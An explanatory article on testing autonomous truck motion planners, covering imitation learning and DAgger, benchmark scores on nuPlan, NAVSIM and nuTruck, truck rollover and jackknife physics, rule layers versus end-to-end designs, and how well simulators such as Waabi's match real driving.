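A truck with a perfect list of the objects around it can still crash because its planner brakes too late or swerves too hard. Engineers therefore test the planner first with a correct description of the road, to find its own mistakes, and then with a flawed one, to see which perception errors it can tolerate.

### How a planner learns from drivers

The simplest training method is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning. Engineers record expert drivers and cut the recordings into examples. Each example pairs a description of the situation, including the truck's speed, the lanes and the nearby vehicles, with the path the driver took over the next few seconds. A neural network produces its own path for each situation, and training adjusts its weights to bring that path closer to the driver's.

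Aurora's planner uses expert recordings differently, as Bagnell (2024) explains in *AI Alignment*. One part of the software proposes many possible paths, and another ranks them. Training adjusts the ranking until the paths that expert drivers took are the most probable. The truck follows the top-ranked path and repeats the process many times a second. Where expert driving is missing or not informative enough, Aurora's staff label virtual tests instead.

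### Why small errors grow

A cloned planner learns only from situations that experts encountered, and experts rarely drift towards the edge of their lane. If the planner's heading is wrong by 0.2 degrees at 65 mph, the truck drifts sideways about 10 centimetres a second. A truck 2.6 metres wide has about half a metre to spare on each side of a standard lane, so it reaches the line in roughly five seconds. The planner has few training examples of that position, so its next error is likely to be larger.

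*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a planner makes a mistake with probability *ε* per step in situations that experts visit, it can make up to *T*²*ε* expected mistakes over *T* steps of its own driving. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be *Tε*. With one mistake in 10,000 steps and ten steps a second, ten seconds of driving would produce 0.01 expected mistakes without this compounding and up to 1 with it. Real planners usually make fewer mistakes than this limit, because a truck that can steer back to the middle of its lane leaves unfamiliar situations quickly.

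The paper's remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). Engineers let the planner drive, record the situations it gets into, ask an expert what to do in each, add the answers to the training data and train again. After enough rounds, the training data covers the planner's typical mistakes, and the expected number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the drive. For a heavy truck, most of this has to happen in simulation, because letting one drift across an interstate to collect examples would be too dangerous. Aurora's *AI Transparency* lists DAgger among the methods that research groups are now adopting and says the company has used this general approach on the road for years.

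### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

The usual open-loop score for a planner is the average distance between its path and the human driver's over the next few seconds, known as displacement error or L2 error. It takes little computation, but it does not distinguish dangerous differences from harmless ones. For example, a plan that drifts half a metre towards a vehicle in the next lane has an error of at most 0.5 metres, while one that slows at 1 m/s² to let a car merge has an error of 4.5 metres after three seconds if the human driver kept a steady speed.

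In a closed-loop test, the planner replans from wherever its last path took the simulated vehicle, so its errors can accumulate. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the simulated vehicle. nuPlan, a benchmark that turns 1,300 hours of recorded driving into 15-second simulations, offers both versions. According to *Mosaic* (2026), nuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and combines progress, speed, comfort and time to collision. A simulation scores zero if the vehicle causes a collision or leaves the road.

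Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that open-loop and closed-loop scores on nuPlan were negatively correlated.

| Planner | Type | Open-loop | Closed-loop, others replayed | Closed-loop, others react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM | Rules | 38 | 76 | 77 |
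| PDM-Closed | Rules | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's own path | Recording | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open is a small network that receives the route and the car's recent motion but no information about other vehicles. It still had the best open-loop score of any planner tested. In one simulation it correctly predicted the human driver's choice of lane, then drifted off the road as its errors built up. IDM, a car-following formula more than twenty years old, beat every purely learned planner in closed loop. PDM-Closed extends IDM by simulating 15 candidate paths and picking the best. Its selection rule closely resembles nuPlan's scoring formula, which helps explain its high score.

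The last row shows that closed-loop scores can mislead too. The human's path scores only 80 when the simulated vehicles react, because those vehicles no longer do what the real ones did. PDM-Closed scores 92, but that does not mean it drives more safely than the human.

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar weakness in nuScenes, the most widely used dataset for open-loop tests. A network that received only the car's own motion and a driving command had an average error of 0.35 metres over three seconds. UniAD, a well-known end-to-end system with cameras, had an error of 0.46 metres when it also received the car's motion, and the same collision rate. Blanking out all the camera images of another system barely worsened its planning. One reason is that 73.9% of the data is straight driving, where continuing as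 before is usually right. But the planned paths of the network without cameras crossed the edge of the road more often, in 2.9% of cases compared with 1.6% for UniAD.

### Where planner benchmarks stand in 2026

Newer open-loop tests check a plan for danger instead of measuring its distance from the human driver's path. NAVSIM starts from a real recording, follows the planned path for four seconds while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, and scores collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort. Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the planners in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

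Displacement error had a correlation of −0.36 with the closed-loop score across seven planners, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. NAVSIM's combined score correlated at 0.90 across eight planners, but the correlation was only 0.45 for its collision score, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. One reason is that all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on collisions, so their scores barely differed. Another is that Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop.

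The comparison includes only eight planners, and it is between two tests rather than between a test and driving on the road. Even the best collision score would be far from adequate for a truck. A score of 99.5 means roughly one at-fault collision in 200 four-second scenes, while the illustrative requirement for a stopped vehicle allowed one collision in 10,000 encounters.

Planners have nevertheless matched human drivers on some of these scales. *PlanWAM* (2026) reports a score of 90.9 on the second version of NAVSIM, 0.6 above the human baseline. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats such scores only as a proxy, because the other vehicles do not react and the planner never has to recover from its own deviations.

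On nuPlan's standard set of 1,118 simulations, the learned planner *CarPLAN* (2026) scored 91.4 with replayed traffic and 84.6 with traffic that reacts to the planner's vehicle. Scores fall in harder situations, as with *GRID-Planner* (2026), which scored 82.6 on the standard set with reacting traffic but 71.2 on a set of difficult situations. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), training a mediocre imitation planner on its own closed-loop failures raised it to first or second place among the learned planners compared.

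Simple methods remain competitive. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports 90.0 for a textbook planner on the standard set, and 79.3 on the difficult one with reacting traffic. Unlike PDM-Closed, this planner does not copy the benchmark's formula in its selection rule. These nuPlan results depend on a perfect list of objects. When planning starts from camera images, performance can fall sharply. On HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark with generated images, UniAD's planner scored 63.2 on easy situations and 9.6 on extreme ones.

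Truck developers can use these benchmarks mainly to reject bad planners. A planner that scores poorly in closed loop on city streets is unlikely to be good on a highway, but a high score is only weak evidence of good highway driving. The nuPlan recordings reach about 15 m/s (34 mph), roughly half a truck's cruising speed, and their simulated vehicle is a car.

### Rollover and nuTruck

nuPlan moves its car by geometry alone, so the car goes where its wheels point, however sharply it turns. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planning for Distributed Electric-drive Trucks*, replaced the car with a truck that has mass, tyre forces and a centre of gravity 1.5 metres above the road. Their benchmark, nuTruck, uses nuPlan's traffic but removes situations in which the truck would hit something even if it followed the human driver's path exactly. The simulated truck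 is a rigid van with three axles, 8 metres long and 10.5 tonnes in mass, whose six wheels steer and drive independently. Its movements closely matched those in TruckSim, a commercial truck simulator. That is a comparison between two simulators, not with a real truck.

When a truck turns, load shifts to its outer wheels. nuTruck measures this by the load transfer ratio, the difference between the loads on the left and right wheels divided by the total. It is 0 when the sides are equal and 1 when the inner wheels carry nothing and are about to lift. For a steady turn on a flat road:

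ratio = 2*ha*/(*wg*)

Here *h* is the height of the centre of gravity, *a* the sideways acceleration, *w* the distance between the left and right wheels and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With nuTruck's values of 1.5 metres for *h* and 2.03 metres for *w*, the inner wheels lift at about 6.6 m/s². If a tall load raises the centre of gravity to 2.5 metres, they lift at about 4.0 m/s². On a curve with a radius of 100 metres, this lowers the speed at which they lift from 58 to 45 mph. Real trucks tip at somewhat lower speeds, because the suspension and tyres let the load lean outwards.

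nuTruck counts a ratio above 0.9 as a rollover and gives that simulation a rollover score of zero. A truck whose ratio never reaches 0.5 gets full marks. The combined score takes both driving and rollover into account. The table gives results with reacting traffic.

| Planner | Driving score | Rollover score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 63.3 | 63.4 | 41.8 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 59.7 | 28.5 | 17.0 |
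| Plan-R1 (learned, trained on cars) | 71.8 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Plan-R1 with a controller that limits rollover | 69.7 | 62.4 | 44.8 |
| CaRL, rear wheels steering opposite to front | 73.4 | 92.9 | 68.2 |
| CaRL, rear wheels locked straight | 81.7 | 75.2 | 61.6 |

Plan-R1 did well on measures of ordinary driving, but it planned turns that a car could take and the truck could not. Miao and colleagues could not retrain it because they had no data on expert truck driving. PDM-Closed did worse than the simpler IDM because its sideways adjustments increased the truck's sideways acceleration, and it evaluated its candidate paths with a model that leaves out forces. The controller that limits rollover helped a great deal, but it sometimes had to depart from the planned path and could not fully make up for a bad plan.

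CaRL learned by trial and error in the truck simulation and controls the steering and driving force directly. Miao and colleagues attribute its better rollover scores partly to a training reward for comfort, since nothing in its training penalised rollover. Its rollover risk increased late in training, when it had learned to drive faster, but a developer who watched only the driving score would have seen progress.

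### Jackknifing, off-tracking and changing loads

nuTruck's vehicle has no trailer, so it cannot show how a tractor-trailer bends. Tests of a highway truck's planner need a vehicle model that includes at least three more effects.

A jackknife happens when the tractor's drive wheels lose their grip and the trailer pushes the tractor round until the two fold together. Braking and turning use the same grip. A truck that brakes at 3 m/s² while turning at 2 m/s² needs √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 m/s² in total, which requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.37, whereas 0.31 would be enough for either one alone. A planner that checks braking and steering separately can therefore approve a path that makes the truck jackknife on a slippery road.

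In a turn, a trailer's wheels cut inside the tractor's path, which is called off-tracking. If the trailer's axles are *L* behind the hitch and the hitch follows a circle of radius *R*, the trailer's wheels settle on a circle of radius √(*R*² − *L*²). With *L* at 12 metres and *R* at 20, that radius is 16 metres, so the trailer runs 4 metres inside the tractor's path, more than a lane width. On a highway curve with a radius of 500 metres, the difference is only 14 centimetres. Off-tracking therefore matters most on ramps and at the intersections near a terminal. A collision check that covers only the tractor would miss a cyclist beside the trailer.

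A truck's load changes how it responds to every command. Braking a 36-tonne truck at 3 m/s² takes about 110 kilonewtons of force. The same force on that truck at 15 tonnes would require a deceleration of about 7 m/s², which could lock the wheels. Testers should repeat each planner test with an empty trailer, a full one and a top-heavy one. They should also repeat some tests with the wrong weight entered, because the truck's own estimate may be wrong.

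### Tests built from the planner's own structure

Benchmarks use recorded traffic, which may never trigger some of the planner's rules. *SafePlanner*, which traced 520 hazardous behaviours in Baidu Apollo to 15 root causes, starts from the planner's code instead. Apollo sorts each moment of driving into one of 14 "scenes", such as following a lane or stopping in an emergency, and each scene runs its own sequence of steps. Kim and colleagues found 80 possible transitions between scenes in the code and could test 30 of them with their simulator's maps.

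They combined these transitions with 32 movements of one other vehicle, such as braking ahead or cutting in, to make 712 starting tests. A search program then varied the other vehicle's position, movement and speed, and kept the tests in which Apollo came closest to failing. Three alarms detected when the car collided, stayed still too long or did not complete its task. In nine hours, random testing found four distinct faults, compared with ten for the full method.

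At most 113 of the 520 failures involved a collision. In the other 407, the car got stuck or failed to complete a manoeuvre, including 157 emergency stops or pull-overs that went wrong. In 65 of those, the car repeatedly changed where it planned to pull over. These failures are serious for a truck because it may stop in a highway lane if it cannot finish pulling over.

In one fault, perception did not reliably detect a stopped car until it was about 20 metres away. Apollo needed only about 6.5 metres to stop, but a step that smooths the path for comfort prevented full braking, and Apollo's car crashed. In another, Apollo would not change lanes because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and its maximum was 3.8 metres.

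The tests used a car at up to 40 km/h with one other vehicle, so the fault counts do not transfer to trucks. The method can still be used on any part of a truck planner that engineers have written as explicit steps, which is likely to include pulling over and stopping even when most of the planner is learned.

### What a rule layer can guarantee

Aurora's invariants are hand-written rules of this kind. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, argues that the traffic code already states some rules clearly, so it makes little sense to hope a network will learn them from examples. Human examples may teach the wrong behaviour, since many drivers roll through stop signs. Invariants also cover situations too rare to learn from, such as a vehicle driving the wrong way on the interstate.

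In Aurora's design, the software proposes only paths that the truck can physically drive. The ranking stage then enforces more complicated rules, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another. If the software rejects every candidate path that breaks a rule, the chosen path obeys that rule. Testers can check this by feeding the planner millions of road descriptions, including strange ones, and confirming that no chosen path breaks the rule.

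This guarantee covers only the road as perception describes it. Bagnell points out that a rule against leaving the roadway needs a meaningful notion of "roadway". In a work zone where cones direct traffic across the old edge line, a planner with an outdated map could obey the rule and drive into the workers. Aurora says that when a truck mishandles a red light, its engineers ask whether it failed to detect the light, misread its colour, mispredicted another driver or made a wrong decision. A rule about red lights can prevent only the last of these. Testers should therefore repeat the rule tests with errors added to the road description, such as a missing vehicle or a lane edge shifted by a metre, and measure how large an error the truck can tolerate.

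Rules can also conflict. If a car stops suddenly ahead and the only free space is the shoulder, the truck cannot both stay in its lane and avoid the collision. Engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and what the truck should do when every candidate path breaks some rule. Otherwise the vehicle can get stuck, as one fault in Apollo shows. At a stop sign, Apollo places an imaginary wall in front of the car and removes it only while the car is in the stop-sign scene. When a change of route made Apollo reclassify the scene after the car's front had crossed the line, the wall stayed and the car never moved again. Testers should deliberately create conflicts between every pair of rules that could apply at once.

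### The case for end-to-end planning

Waabi takes the end-to-end approach. It holds that a truck must handle situations it has never met in training or testing, and it trains and tests its driving models in a closed-loop simulator. The end-to-end approach keeps information that hand-designed interfaces discard, and it does not depend on a list of rules that covers every situation. Training in closed loop also deals directly with accumulating errors, because the planner practises recovering from its own mistakes.

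Urmson argues that developers of pure end-to-end systems will patch the output with separate code each time the system misbehaves, until nobody can maintain the patches. He expects that any system sold as end-to-end will in practice contain something else. Guan and colleagues partly agree, since many modern end-to-end systems keep some structure that engineers can inspect. They think the useful question is where to place that structure.

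Published results don't settle the dispute. Rule-based planners have done well on nuPlan, but with perfect perception, where rules are strongest. *RAD-LAD* (2026) notes that planners trained by imitation alone often break safety constraints in closed loop. This supports having rules, but Waabi does not rely on imitation alone. Neither Aurora nor Waabi has published closed-loop results on a shared truck benchmark. For now, Aurora's approach has the advantage that outsiders could check at least some of its behaviour rule by rule.

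### Setting a pass mark when a crash may be unavoidable

Some drivers cut in so closely that nobody could stop in time, so testers commonly set the pass mark by comparing the truck with a model of an attentive human driver who has a fixed reaction time and is driving the same truck. The truck must avoid every collision that the model avoids, and do no worse than the model in the collisions that the model can't avoid. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, includes a driver model of this kind.

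In a worked example, a truck is travelling at 29 m/s (65 mph) when a car cuts in at a steady 22 m/s, so the gap closes at 7 m/s. The model driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and the air brakes take another 0.5 to build up force, for a delay of 2 seconds. The automated truck's delay is 1.5 seconds. Both then brake at 5 m/s², about what a loaded truck can do on dry concrete. To avoid a collision, they need a gap of:

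gap = 7*t* + 7²/(2 × 5)

The model driver needs 18.9 metres and the automated truck 15.4.

| Gap at cut-in | Model driver | Automated truck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Avoids, 6.1 m to spare | Avoids, 9.6 m to spare | Pass |
| 20 m | Avoids, 1.1 m to spare | Avoids, 4.6 m to spare | Pass |
| 15 m | Hits at 6.2 m/s | Hits at 2.0 m/s | Pass, with a milder collision |
| 10 m | Hits at 7 m/s | Hits at 7 m/s | Pass, but uninformative |

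With a starting gap of 20 metres, the truck would hit the car at 4.9 m/s if a software update delayed its braking to 2.5 seconds. The model driver avoids that collision, so the new version would fail.

The truck could not have swerved safely at 15 metres. The gap closes in 2.1 seconds, and a smooth full-lane change in that time requires a peak sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s². A truck with a tall load tips over at about 4 m/s². Swerving here could turn a minor collision into a rollover, so the pass criterion has to include the load transfer ratio as well as contact with the car.

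The result depends heavily on the model driver. With a total delay of 1.5 seconds instead of 2, the driver would need 3.5 metres less, and the update would have to meet a stricter standard. With braking of only 3 m/s², the driver would need 22.2 metres, so the collision at 20 metres would count as unavoidable. Engineers should adjust the model's braking for load and road surface, and set both its braking and its reaction time before they see any results, so that a company can't pass a failing planner by choosing a slower driver.

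A driver model that only reacts also sets too low a standard, because expert drivers anticipate. They often notice a car edging towards their lane and ease off before it crosses the line. If the truck had slowed by 2 m/s before the cut-in, it would have needed a gap of only 10 metres, and the collision at 15 metres would not have happened. Aurora also compares its planner with its trained drivers, for example by checking when each would begin a right turn.

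## Checking that simulation matches the road

In the worked cut-in test, the automated truck avoided the car with 4.6 metres to spare when the starting gap was 20 metres. That result assumes that the simulated brakes engage as quickly as the real ones. If the real brakes take half a second longer, the margin shrinks by 3.5 metres to 1.1 metres. Engineers therefore need to measure how closely the simulator matches the road before they count a simulated pass as evidence.

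### Kinds of simulation

Simulators differ in how much of the real world they replace. Log replay plays a recorded drive back to the software. Object-level simulation skips the sensors and gives the planner a list of vehicles and lanes, as nuPlan and nuTruck do. It uses little enough compute to make the huge number of runs that importance sampling still needs practical.

Sensor simulation, which tests perception and planning together, can use a physics engine or neural reconstruction. In a physics engine, artists build the road and vehicles as 3D models, and the program calculates how light and laser pulses travel between them and the sensors. Some effects are very hard to calculate, such as mirror-like reflections in camera images, stray lidar returns from exhaust and fog, and radar echoes that bounce off several surfaces (Waabi, 2022). Neural reconstruction starts from a recorded drive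 instead. A program adjusts a 3D model of the scene until images produced from the recorded camera positions match the recorded images. The program can then produce images from slightly different positions, and engineers can add or remove vehicles. Waabi's simulator, Waabi World, combines reconstruction with simplified physics.

| Kind | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Perception on real sensor data; the planner's choice at each recorded moment | The consequences of driving differently |
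| Object-level simulation | The planner, over very many runs | Perception errors, unless engineers add them |
| Sensor simulation, physics engine | The whole software, including in scenes that nobody has recorded | Dirt, odd reflections and other details missing from the models |
| Sensor simulation, neural reconstruction | The whole software, close to a recorded drive | Reliable views from places the recording did not cover |

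Closed-loop tests differ in what reacts to the vehicle. In Bench2Drive, other traffic reacts, but the scenes come from a game engine. AlpaSim, one of the newer simulators that *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers, reconstructs real scenes and generates images along whatever path the vehicle takes. The other vehicles in AlpaSim may still not react. In the tests in *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting the open-source driving software openpilot, those vehicles repeat their recorded movements.

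### When the truck departs from the recording

Suppose a truck was travelling at a steady 29 m/s when its sensors recorded a car following 40 metres behind. Engineers replay the recording with new software, which brakes at 2 m/s² for four seconds and then holds 21 m/s. The gap shrinks by 16 metres during braking and by another 8 metres every second after that. The recorded car hits the trailer seven seconds after braking begins. A real driver would have slowed down, so the crash is a false alarm.

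Replay can also hide a danger. If the new software changes lanes in front of a car, the recorded car keeps its recorded speed, whereas a real driver might accelerate to close the gap. The lane change then succeeds in the replay but might fail on the road. Simulated traffic that reacts removes both of these errors but introduces another, because the modeled drivers may be too polite or too aggressive.

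The sensor data have the same weakness. After a lane change, the truck's cameras are about 3.7 metres from where they were in the recording. The side of a van that was hidden before may now be in view, and the reconstruction has to guess what it looks like. In *Lao Siji*'s tests, a run scores zero if the vehicle leaves the route corridor by 4 metres or more, so the results provide little information about larger departures. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, warn that a learned simulator that matches its recordings may not stay accurate once the vehicle takes a different path.

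### Waabi's paired test

The most direct check is to drive a real truck and a simulated one through the same situation and compare them. Waabi does the real drive first, because nobody can stage the same highway traffic twice. *DriveE2E* (2025), which rebuilds real intersections in simulation, gives this as one reason for having no controlled road tests of its own. Urtasun (2025) describes Waabi's method in *Simulator realism*, and Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* adds some details from an interview with Raquel Urtasun, the company's founder and chief executive.

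1. A truck drives on the highway and records its camera, radar and lidar data, along with the internal state of the driving software.
2. Engineers choose a moment in the recording and rebuild the scene as a digital twin, with the same vehicles, weather, light and road surface.
3. The same release of the driving software takes control of a simulated truck from that moment. The simulator generates the sensor data, moves the truck and imitates gear shifts and the delays of the onboard computer.
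4. The run lasts about 20 seconds, because no simulator can follow complicated traffic for much longer. Waabi repeats the procedure for many thousands of such snippets.
5. A program compares the path of the simulated truck with that of the real one and calculates a score:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports an average of 99.7%. A paired test is stronger than the common practice of comparing overall statistics because it compares the real and simulated trucks event by event. If both trucks brake hard once every 1,000 miles, their overall statistics match, but Urtasun points out that the real truck may be braking for shredded tyres on a highway and the simulated one for pedestrians who are not there.

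### What 99.7% can mean

Urtasun explained the figure by saying that when a truck travelling at 30 metres a second advances 30 metres, Waabi can predict where everything will be "within 10 centimeters", an error of about 0.3%. If the error grows in proportion to distance, a 20-second run covers 600 metres and ends with an error of 1.8 metres. An error of that size along the lane is usually harmless, since the truck covers 1.8 metres in 0.06 seconds. A sideways error of 1.8 metres is serious because a truck has only about half a metre to spare on each side, so it would end more than a metre inside the next lane.

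The published formula does not separate forward error from sideways error. If a simulated truck matched the real one perfectly except that it finished one metre to the side, over the lane line, its error would be only 0.17% of the distance travelled.

Urtasun's post also doesn't define "average relative distance". It might be the error at the end of the run divided by the distance travelled, an average over the run, or an error measured afresh over each short stretch. If it is measured afresh every second, 0.3% is 9 centimetres, and the error after 20 seconds depends on how the separate errors add up. Independent random errors would partly cancel and leave about 40 centimetres. An error caused by a constant mistake in acceleration would grow with the square of time and reach 36 metres.

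Easy driving may raise the score. On an empty, straight road, a crude simulator that kept the truck in its lane but drove it at 30.09 m/s instead of 30 would also finish 1.8 metres off and score 99.7%. All five example runs in Waabi's post involve lane changes or merging traffic.

| Manoeuvre | Score |
|---|---|
| Changes lanes to give space to a vehicle on the shoulder, then returns | 99.8% |
| Lets other vehicles merge | 99.7% |
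| Changes lanes to take an exit | 99.3% |
| Changes lanes for merging traffic | 99.3% |
| Changes lanes because of a slow truck, then returns | 99.0% |

The five runs average 99.4%, and the lowest has an error more than three times the reported average. A 1% error over 600 metres is 6 metres, which is more than the truck's margin in the cut-in example. Five runs are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that the overall average includes many easier runs. Publishing the score of a deliberately simple simulator on the same snippets would show how much of the 99.7% comes from uneventful driving.

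A high average can also include a few very poor scores. If 990 of 1,000 runs scored 99.8% and the other ten averaged 89.8%, an average error of 61 metres, the overall score would still be 99.7%. Errors that large are plausible. Urtasun notes that the real and simulated paths will differ greatly if the real truck brakes hard for something that is not there and the simulator does not reproduce the false detection. Those ten runs may be the most important for safety, so Waabi should publish the distribution of scores for each type of event, especially the worst ones.

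The treatment of other drivers also needs explaining. According to the post, the digital twin captures their precise behaviour, but the drivers also react to the simulated truck. No simulator could predict that a particular driver will change lanes 12 seconds into the run, so either the simulator uses the recorded movements, or traffic made little difference to the truck in most snippets. Outsiders also do not know how Waabi chose the snippets, or whether it had used the same drives to develop the simulator.

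In the article that Transport Topics republished, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Wayve, a British developer of driving software, calls a 99.7% match a strong result but adds that "without technical details, its significance is unclear". Wayve prefers combining real and virtual testing, so Shotton has a commercial interest in the argument, but he is right about the missing details. Waabi still deserves credit for publishing a figure. In February 2026 its score was unchanged and other companies had released nothing similar, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026). Waymo told Axios that, based on internal benchmarks, its own simulator was the most realistic to date.

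### Whether the verdicts agree

Two paths can be close together while one truck hits an obstacle and the other just misses it. Engineers who use simulation to pass or fail software therefore need to compare verdicts as well as paths. Suppose a team runs 1,000 paired tests:

| | Passes on the road | Fails on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 960 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 20 | 15 |

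The verdicts agree in 97.5% of the tests, but the simulator misses 5 of the 20 real failures. A simulator in which the truck never failed would be useless, yet its verdicts would agree in 98% of the tests. The share of real failures that the simulator reproduces, 75% in this example, matters more than overall agreement. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the 5 missed failures false confidence and the 20 failures that occurred only in simulation false alarms, and they want researchers to publish the whole table.

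Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and sorted the measurements into four types: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used more than one type and only three used all four, so most cannot be used to trace an error in a simulated image through to a wrong verdict on safety.

One of the clearest physical comparisons, *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025), tested two driving systems with a toy-sized car on an indoor track and in a game-engine copy of that track. One system was modular, with lidar and a conventional planner, and the other was a single network that steered from camera images. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

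| Test | System | Real failures | Simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straight sections | Modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Obstacles in an unfamiliar room | Modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Obstacles on straight sections | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | End-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
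| Obstacles in an unfamiliar room | End-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator predicted the results of the easy tests correctly, but on the hard ones it overestimated performance in some cases and underestimated it in others. To find out why, the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles. It then passed all eight runs on the bend both in simulation and in reality, and the typical distance between real and simulated paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. Perception had caused the failures, which did not appear in simulation because the simulated lidar data was clean. The researchers also had the end-to-end system drive the real car using simulated images. It still failed all five runs on the bend, so a better model of the car's motion would not have helped.

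The motion model had errors too. The simulated car travelled 30% too far for a given throttle command and stopped in 12% less distance than the real one. Its left turns were 45% too tight, perhaps because the model had been tuned on right turns. A 12% error in a truck's 141-metre braking distance would be 17 metres, more than the 15-metre stopping margin.

These percentages do not apply to trucks, because the car moved at around walking pace or slower, there were few runs, and commercial simulators are far more elaborate than the one in the experiment. The method of replacing one part at a time to find where the gap comes from is still useful for trucks. Mixed reality, which adds simulated objects to a real vehicle's sensor data, gave the results closest to the real ones. Waabi also uses it on its test track.

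### The right output for the wrong reason

Even when perception gives the same output in simulation as on the road, it may be relying on different parts of the image. Suppose engineers insert a stopped trailer into a reconstructed highway scene and the software leaves a faint bright edge around it. The detector reports the trailer at 250 metres, as required, but it may be responding to the edge, which would not be there on the road.

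In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), from the University of Warwick and partners, tested how well matching outputs from a perception model indicate that it used matching evidence. They trained ten image generators to produce artificial versions of real street scenes, and used 96 pairs of real and artificial images for each generator. Three fixed perception models processed the images: one estimated a steering angle, one marked the area where a car could drive, and one marked lane lines.

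A program finds the parts of an image that decide a model's output by changing the image as little as possible until the output shifts by a set amount. The parts it has to change most are the decisive ones. The researchers mapped these parts in the real image and in the artificial one, then measured the difference between the maps. They call this measure decisive-feature fidelity, and a lower value means that the model relied on more similar evidence in the two images.

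Similar outputs did not guarantee that the model used similar evidence. Output agreement had weak rank correlations with the difference in evidence (+0.22 for steering, −0.14 for drivable area and −0.09 for lane lines), rather than the strong negative correlation that such a guarantee would produce. In 426 of 2,880 cases, the artificial image looked good by the usual measures but the model used noticeably different evidence. Poles, traffic lights and vegetation tended to matter less in the artificial images than in the real ones.

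The researchers ran a control experiment to check that the measure could detect a known fault. They trained one copy of the steering model to read a small patch in the corner of the image instead of the road, and another copy to keep using the road. They set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original model, which meant that comparing outputs could not have distinguished them. For the copy that read the patch, the measured difference in evidence was 2.1 times as large as for the other copy, and the map concentrated on the patch.

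The study used single camera images from cars in only three scenes, although a check on two more scenes gave similar results. Its generators also simulated the road poorly. The drivable areas the model marked in real and artificial images overlapped by only about 45% on average, and three of the ten generators produced visibly broken pictures. Output agreement might be a better guide in a simulator that matches the road closely. A second method of locating the evidence gave similar measurements for drivable area but very different ones for steering and lane lines. Safaei and colleagues therefore offer the measure as a way to flag suspicious scenes for review and do not treat a good value as proof of safety. A truck developer could use it to compare real and simulated images of the same distant trailer, which would take about one second of computing per image.

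### Using an imperfect simulator to save road tests

A simulator with known errors can still reduce the number of road tests needed. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical technique called control variates to do this. Suppose a team wants to know the average time gap between its truck and the vehicle ahead. The team measures 2.1 seconds over 100 real drives. Simulations of the same 100 drives give 2.3 seconds, and 10,000 other simulated drives on the same route give 2.5 seconds.

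The 100 real drives apparently took place in slightly denser traffic than usual, since the simulated gap for them is 0.2 seconds below the wider average. The team corrects for this by adding 0.2 seconds, multiplied by a weight that depends on how closely real and simulated results correlate. With a weight of 0.9, the estimate becomes 2.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 2.28 seconds. The simulator's constant error of 0.2 seconds does not affect the estimate, because the calculation uses only differences between simulated results.

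With *n* real drives, *k* extra simulated ones and a correlation of *ρ* between real and simulated results, the best choice of weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by:

1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*)

When *k* is very large, this is about 1 − *ρ*². A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to 19%, so about 190 real drives give as precise an estimate as 1,000 would without a simulator. At a correlation of 0.5 the team needs about 750 drives, and at 0.3 about 910. A better simulator saves more drives, but the technique doesn't require the team to trust the simulator blindly.

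The method works for averages that a team can measure on real drives, such as following gaps. Luo and colleagues state that it does not address extreme results or known types of failure, which need separate tests. If no real drive in the sample ended in a collision, the team cannot calculate how well simulated collisions predict real ones.

### Relying on events that nobody recorded

The central difficulty with all simulator checks is that engineers check a simulator against recorded events, then rely on it for events that were never recorded. Urtasun argues that road driving cannot supply enough dangerous events because severe accidents happen only about once in 10 million miles. For the same reason, paired tests contain almost no severe accidents. Urtasun told Tech Brew that a match across very many situations would basically prove that simulation and the real world did not differ, but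 it would prove this only for situations like those tested.

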